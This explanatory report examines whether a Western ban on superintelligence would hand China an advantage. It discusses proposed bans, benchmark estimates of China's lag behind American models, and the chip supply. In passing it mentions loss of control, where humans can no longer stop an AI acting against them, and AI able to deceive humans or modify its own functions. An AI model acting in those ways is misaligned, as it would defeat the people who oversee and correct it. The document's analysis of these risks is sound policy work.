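# China's AI development and whether a Western ban on superintelligence would help or hurt the West

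## What a Western ban would forbid, and the argument that China would gain

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one, but several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2025, scientists, public figures and some legislators have asked governments to ban it. Their main fear is loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Opponents of a ban answer that China would build superintelligence anyway, so democracies would give up their position without becoming safer. The prospect of American developers slowing down while China carries on has become one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial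 superintelligence* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before superintelligence, is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Observers disagree about whether it already exists. In *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) wrote that some experts believed AGI was already here, while Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still called it theoretical. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date, so the models that qualify change as the field advances.

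Developers build a frontier model in stages. They first secure compute, the computing power for training and running models, which depends mainly on the number and quality of AI chips. They also gather data, mostly vast amounts of text and code. In the first and longest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. Later phases reward the model for following instructions and solving problems, many of them in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. After testing, the developer releases the model either as a service run on its own machines or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A law could intervene at any of these stages. Compute is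 the hardest to hide. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that American data centres are reaching gigawatt scale and hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

"The West" is a loose term for the countries that might pass such a law. Nearly all of its frontier developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Europe and the East Asian allies matter mostly for their role in the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. A ban by Europe alone would leave most frontier developers free to continue, and it would give China very little advantage because Europe does little of the frontier work. The argument that China would gain therefore concerns a ban that binds American developers.

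### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through the same petition by the campaign group Ekō.

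The people calling for a prohibition are unusually varied in profession and politics. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

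At the same time, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, and 73% favoured robust regulation, while 12% opposed strong regulation. The institute campaigns for the result it reported, and the 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent stop. The figures also concern whether anyone should build superhuman AI, so a respondent who wanted everyone to stop could still object to the United States stopping while China continued.

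The Statement leaves that last question open. It names no country, no enforcing body and no order in which governments should act. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Much of the disagreement since then has been between people who have different policies in mind.

### Four measures that people confuse

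A unilateral ban would legally bar developers in Western countries from developing superintelligence, whatever China does. The closest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled in full on 23 September. It is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but it shows roughly what such a law would have to contain.

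Superintelligence was evidently hard to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have outlawed AGI as well. The later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable enough to disempower humanity, even if its abilities are otherwise narrow.

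The bill would also restrict AI that falls well short of superintelligence. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call reported that it would also prohibit "precursor characteristics" in AI, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some margin is probably unavoidable, since a developer cannot be sure before a training run how capable the result will be. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

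Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek a worldwide prohibition through agreements with other countries and export controls that limit sales of AI chips, chipmaking machines and memory to China. But the American prohibition would not depend on those efforts succeeding, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement.

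Those critics want a conditional ban instead, which would take effect or stay in effect only if other named countries, above all China, accepted the same ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed such an arrangement, under a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders has favoured both kinds of ban. He had asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in May for progress towards a treaty, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

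Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without halting it, so that safety work can catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for this in September 2026. Pacing does not limit what developers may eventually build, and neither does ordinary safety regulation, which attaches duties to development and release. For example, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* would write terms such as "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization" into federal law. These terms belong to a system in which frontier developers are inspected and allowed to continue.

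### The objection in five premises

The claim that China would gain from a Western ban is usually a single sentence. Written out in full, it rests on five premises.

1. Chinese developers could reach superintelligence without Western ones ahead of them.
2. They would try.
3. China's own rules would not stop them.
4. China would not stop because the West did.
5. The first country to reach superintelligence gains a lasting advantage and keeps control of the system.

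The conclusion is that the West is worse off banning superintelligence than building it.

Premise 1 mentions Western developers because a ban would also change conditions for Chinese ones. A company that trails a leader can study the leader's products and copy its methods, and under a ban Chinese companies would have no Western leader to learn from. Premises 3 and 4 concern different reasons Beijing might hold its own companies back. It might do so for domestic reasons, regardless of what Washington did, or in response to a Western halt, either under a treaty or by following the West's example.

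Together, the first four premises imply that China would build superintelligence while the West abstained. The objection depends on the fifth premise to show that this would be a lasting loss for the West and the rest of the world. The same premise is needed to show that the West would benefit from building superintelligence first, because a country that lost control of its superintelligence would have won nothing.

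The objection doesn't require certainty about every premise. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A defender can reply that a 41% chance of permanent subordination to Beijing is bad enough. Doubt about one premise therefore weakens the argument but doesn't necessarily defeat it, and much depends on how large the loss in premise 5 is.

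The strength of the objection also depends on the measure, and it applies most directly to a unilateral ban. Under a conditional ban, the West stops only if China accepts the same terms, so the worry that China might cheat replaces premise 4. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, raises both concerns. It warns that a unilateral halt could erode existing advantages, and it notes that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them.

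When used against ordinary regulation, the argument must also assume that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) identifies and rejects three assumptions behind that version: that a burst of speed yields a durable lead, that removing rules produces the burst, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure on balance. The argument against a ban does not need the second assumption, because a ban stops the forbidden work by definition.

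### Who makes the objection, and who rejects it

The ideas behind premise 5 reached American policy circles before anyone proposed a bill. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials adopted three beliefs from the AI world after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. By May 2025 Sexton had summarized the resulting view, writing that superintelligence is risky to build and that letting China build it first "is even riskier".

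Within weeks of the Statement, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute used the argument against it. In a reply quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), he pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's superintelligence plans and wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, made much the same argument. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, says China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" and could gain a decisive lead as a result. Castro states premises 4 and 5 and takes the first three for granted.

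President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both made this argument in September 2026. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (India Today, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He made the same point at the United Nations on 22 September, this time naming superintelligence. Bessent said that AI labs should answer for their creations but that staying ahead of China was important. His remarks are paraphrased in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that drew on a Reuters report.

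House Speaker Mike Johnson made the argument most explicitly. On 15 September he told reporters that a moratorium was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier he had used the same reasoning on CNN against government regulation in general, according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). He also accepted the need for "some guardrails". His remarks do not distinguish between a ban, pacing and ordinary rules, which would be unlikely to reduce the American lead equally.

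Those who reject the objection dispute different premises. Sanders disputes premise 4. He compares the problem to nuclear arms control and says that if Ronald Reagan could negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev, an American president can negotiate with Xi. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, likewise hopes that Chinese developers will see the same risks and agree to slow down together. Others dispute premise 5. Beall (2025), in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", though he also wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, and he made any deal conditional on verification. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the expected harm from losing control is high enough.

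Amodei is somewhere between the camps. He wants to slow down, and he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not. The commentators Qi interviewed dismissed the whole American debate. In their view, the advocates of slowing down and the opponents of a moratorium both want to hold China back.

### Relative and absolute disadvantage

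"Worse off" in the conclusion has two meanings, and speakers switch between them without saying so. It can refer to the West's position relative to China, or to how safe, free and prosperous people in the West are in absolute terms, whoever leads. Johnson's "edge" and Trump's talk of winning are relative. The fear of losing control is about absolute welfare, since a system that nobody can stop would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals.

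Relative and absolute gains do not always go together. If a Chinese superintelligence designed a cancer drug and Western hospitals bought it, China would move further ahead, but Western patients would also live longer. If an American company built superintelligence first and could not control it, the United States would be ruined despite having led the race. Relative and absolute losses are harder to separate in military matters, because a state that falls far enough behind may have to accept whatever its rival demands. How likely that is depends on how large and lasting the first country's advantage would be, which is the subject of premise 5.

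A ban would do some harm to the West even if China did not exist. Castro's statement for ITIF begins its list of harms with slower medical and scientific progress, lower productivity and higher prices for American families. The extent of the harm depends on how much AI the law still allows. Many signatories of the Statement believe that controllable tools for particular problems would deliver most of the benefits. The pause on advanced AI in the Sanders–Casar bill, however, would for as long as it lasted hold back general-purpose models that are nowhere near superintelligence. Any ban should be compared with a future in which the West builds superintelligence. It could leave Western countries poorer or weaker than they are today and still be the better choice, if building superintelligence would leave them even worse off.

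## How far Chinese models are behind

Nobody can test premise 1 directly, because Chinese developers have never worked without Western ones ahead of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Researchers can still measure the American lead, the number of months between an American model reaching a capability level and a Chinese model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, and most of the careful ones are between four and eight months.

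### The Chinese developers

China's leading developers include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the younger companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). DeepSeek made the group famous in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on AI risk.

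DeepSeek's main models of 2026 are V4 Pro, which American officials tested in April, and V4.1 Flash, released in September. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro later in the year. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Xiaomi has the MiMo-V2.6 series, and Alibaba's newest large model is Qwen 4. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, although Alibaba offers Qwen 4 only as a service.

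Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Having so many companies makes Chinese progress less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't shorten the American lead, which is measured against the best Chinese model at a given date. 80,000 Hours reports that the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

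### How to calculate a lead

Most estimates begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model that has results on at least four of them. Epoch AI statistically estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of the same benchmarks. It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a ten-point difference should represent about the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

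Epoch AI's data from the first half of 2026 include these four models:

| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the Chinese model that matched GPT-5, came out about 8.4 months after it, so the simplest estimate of the lead is 8.4 months. This may overstate the lead, because Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

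Epoch AI therefore takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model in the data to beat Kimi K2.6's score by more than a point. By this method, the American lead was about five months on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. The lead then grew by a day every day until a Chinese developer released a better model. The average lead over a long period is therefore longer than the lead on the day of a big Chinese launch, when most of the headlines appear.

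Any single pair of models is a weak basis for estimating the gap. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

### The main estimates

Chinese models were seven months behind, averaged over every day from 2023 to December 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

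Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. People often quote this as the Chinese figure because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. It is lower than seven months partly because an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag rises to six months.

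The average difference in the same data is eight ECI points. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is roughly seven months of American progress. Six or seven months is probably closer than four to what most people mean by "behind".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, is one of two government bodies that have run their own tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks covering several fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI, but it isn't obvious which way that would bias the result, because a long lead is flattering and a short one helps to justify more support for American companies.

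Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on cyber tasks, recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks that a model must work through over many steps. AISI measured only cyber skills, and the lag differed even between these two kinds of task, so the estimate should not be applied to AI in general.

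80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models are six and a half months behind American ones overall. It points out that Chinese developers stay this close even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power.

### Why percentages tell a different story

Some well-known estimates use percentages instead, which make the gap look almost closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey, reported that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, found a gap of 9 percent in May and a record low of 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it was about 3 percent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an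 article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives both the Stanford figure and the October figure. CAISI had meanwhile placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

These findings can all be correct. A percentage gap compares two scores on the same day, while a lead in months measures the time between the dates when each side reached the same score. Suppose the best American model scores 96 out of 100 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 93. The gap is about 3 percent. But the last few questions are usually the hardest, and if American models needed ten months to climb from 93 to 96, the lead is ten months. Now suppose American models have climbed from 20 to 60 on a new, difficult test in three months, and a Chinese model scores 30. Its score is half that of the best American model, but it is less than three months behind.

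Old tests make rivals look closer than they are, because all the models' scores bunch near the top. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all models with one fixed set is a mistake.

Percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 is about 4 percent below GPT-5.5's 158.2. If every score were 100 points lower, the two models would score 51.6 and 58.2, and the gap would be 11 percent.

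The choice of tests can also greatly change the measured gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes its own index. In late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is a gap of 28 percent. Seven weeks earlier, *China Daily* had reported a gap of 3 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 was a large improvement, but Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method. Some of the benchmarks it added, including one on how often a model makes things up, count against the Chinese models.

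Measuring the gap in months hides changes in the speed of progress. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A seven-month lead is worth about eight points at the faster pace and three and a half at the slower one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that the length of software task that models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind can complete tasks only about 30 percent as long as the leader can. Months are still the better unit for premise 1, which is about whether and when China would arrive. The size of the capability difference matters more for premise 5, because it determines what the leader could do in the meantime.

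### Errors in both directions

Nearly all the estimates date a model from its public release. This understates the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months beforehand, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lead, which would raise Epoch AI's average from seven months to nine. The size of the correction is the analyst's personal estimate, which nobody outside the companies can check, but an upward correction is probably right. Anthropic, for example, initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users because of its hacking abilities.

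Training for benchmarks can also make Chinese models look closer to the best American ones than they are. A developer can train a model on questions like those in public benchmarks and raise its scores without improving it as much at other work. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and suggests that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" between Kimi K3 and the two best American models.

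SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found no sign that Chinese companies exaggerate their models' test scores more than American companies do. Across 194 comparisons, developers' own scores averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no statistically significant difference between the two countries. These comparisons cannot show whether Chinese developers train their models for the tests, because doing so would also inflate the scores that independent testers get from the same public questions.

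Other errors make the lead look longer than it is. A strong Chinese model with too few benchmark results gets no ECI score, so China's place in the index is based on an older, weaker model. Epoch AI's general averages also end in December 2025 and May 2026, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models may have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. These errors are probably smaller than the ones that make the lead look shorter, although nobody has estimated the size of most of them.

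The lead also varies by skill. Chinese models seem to be closest in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself, and GLM-5.2 reached the top of one global ranking for it. Yu conceded that Chinese models were weaker at harder reasoning and at using tools. Results conflict even within cyber work. When American and British officials tested Kimi K3 on building exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. CAISI cautioned that its cyber score for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

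GLM-5.3, released only weeks later, did much better. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on that benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Mythos Preview was then about four months old. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and argues for tighter controls on China. A broader collection of cyber benchmarks puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

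### Whether the lead has shrunk since 2023

The lead is clearly shorter than it was in May 2024, when it was 14 months. Most of the drop came before 2026. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told *China Daily* that China had gone from two or three years behind to two or three months. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which the lead never exceeded 14 months, and the second is shorter than almost every measurement.

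Kimi K3 came closest to justifying that optimism. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026), but Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, 37 days after Fable 5. On the Artificial Analysis index, it trailed only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up. The newsletter Interconnects was more cautious, suggesting that the lead had fallen from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five months. The poor cyber results and Moonshot's own admission support the more cautious view.

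By November the Americans had widened their lead again. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Tom's Hardware forecast that the lead could reach nine months, up from an estimate of three to six in September. The forecast assumes that tighter controls on rented chips and on copying from American models will slow Chinese developers down.

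The gap in capability has shrunk less than the gap in time. Open-weight models trailed by about seven ECI points on average between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and by eight in early 2026. The lead is much smaller than it was in early 2024, but it has not shrunk steadily towards zero, and the latest evidence suggests that it is growing.

### What nobody has measured

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they had no American models to learn from. The measured gap is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would advance under a Western ban.

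Benchmarks also reveal little about how each company does its research, which matters more as AI systems begin to do some of it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk points out, so a model that can code by itself can help build its successor. Chinese models are strong at coding, and Chinese companies could already be using them this way. There appears to be no public measurement of how much of their research they have automated, or how much faster their research has become as a result.

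Small differences here could soon outweigh a lead of a few months. Suppose the United States is eight ECI points ahead and both countries advance by 14 points a year. If automation doubled only the American pace, the lead would grow to 22 points after a year, which China would need about 19 months to cover at its own pace. If automation doubled only the Chinese pace, China would catch up in about seven months. Public benchmarks would show either change only after the companies released the resulting models.

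## China's supply of AI chips

Chips are the main thing Chinese developers lack. How long the shortage lasts matters for premise 1, because if a ban outlasted it, China could train models as large as any American ones.

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days. A developer with a sixteenth as many chips would need 1,600 days, more than four years, and the model would be out of date long before the run ended. The developer would instead train a smaller model or look for a method that needs fewer operations. But finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers test their ideas in many smaller runs, as Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The developer also needs the same chips to answer customers' questions.

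Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the method, which is to divide a chip's peak speed at a standard type of arithmetic by the H100's. This allows different chips to be compared, but it ignores memory and software, which partly determine how fast the chips work in practice.

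### From lithography machines to memory

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Chinese engineers have reportedly built partial EUV prototypes, but CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, thinks these are probably far from reliable. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

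TSMC makes Nvidia's newest chips with a process that fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses in mass production fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to persist through 2030.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. A large chip is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, and AI chips are very large. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips usable. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, probably made the processors in its newest model smaller for this reason. Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend AI chips take around eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product,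 compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

SMIC nevertheless has enough capacity to make processors in large numbers, and memory is the more immediate bottleneck. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month.

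AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The stacks sit next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Nvidia buys them from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. The United States has banned sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks just before the ban took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. China's main memory manufacturer, CXMT, began 2026 with very little HBM production and is three to four years behind the global leaders, according to CEIAS.

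Huawei has had to design its products around whatever memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates that its 2026 production consists of:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips, which matches the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM out of 1.5 million. But if CXMT also supplies the memory for the 950PR, as Epoch AI thinks it could, about two-thirds of Huawei's chips contain Chinese memory, most of it the slower kind. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. It is suited to processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but less suited to generating the reply, which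 requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output would come to 23 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 times Huawei's 880,000. Even if Huawei's output were at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range and Nvidia's at the bottom, Huawei's would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

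80,000 Hours gives an overall ratio of about 50 to one between the United States and China. Its accuracy depends on which chips are counted. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which adds to the American total, while Cambricon, Alibaba and others add to China's. Foreign memory makes an even bigger difference. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and no slower substitutes, Nvidia would outproduce it by nearly 200 to one in 2026.

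Comparisons that count chips rather than computing power make China look stronger. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market. Some American claims exaggerate the US lead in chip numbers. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic that American companies' chip output was probably greater than China's by "two orders of magnitude", or about 100 times. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 are 4.5 million chips for Nvidia and 800,000 for Huawei, a ratio of less than six to one.

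The 16-fold American advantage reported by 80,000 Hours is in total computing power, not a year's production. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, allows a rough check. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. China would then have had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the world about 22 million. Even if every chip outside China had been American, the ratio would have been only ten to one. It has probably risen since, because Nvidia's production in 2026 alone is about as large as that world total. Sixteen to one is plausible for late 2026, but far from certain. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at roughly 11 to one even if the US government tightens its controls.

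Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system connects as many as 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But data moving between distant parts of such a large system can be delayed, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge its performance. Huawei's software is also years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is therefore probably further behind Nvidia in practice than on paper.

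China is much stronger in the last two steps of the chain, data centres and electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, according to Chhabra. Its grid has 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regions typically have a margin of 15%. A shortage of power could delay new data centres in the United States. China also builds infrastructure faster. These strengths help to offset the extra power that Chinese chips need for the same work, but for now China can house and power far more AI chips than it can obtain.

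### How Chinese companies get American compute

80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies can buy some of these chips legally. Until April 2025 they bought the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, and spent almost $18 billion on it. The US government then imposed a licence requirement and lifted it in July, after which the Chinese government restricted imports.

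Much the same happened with the far more powerful H200. The US government approved its sale to China in January 2026, on condition that the chips stayed inside the country. That month, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block them, and Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, according to AI Central, a newsletter. No purchase could therefore satisfy both governments, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. There were reports in August that Beijing might relent, but TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described shipments as highly uncertain.

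Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. The cards are made for gaming and design and fall just below the limits in the export rules, so the purchases are legal.

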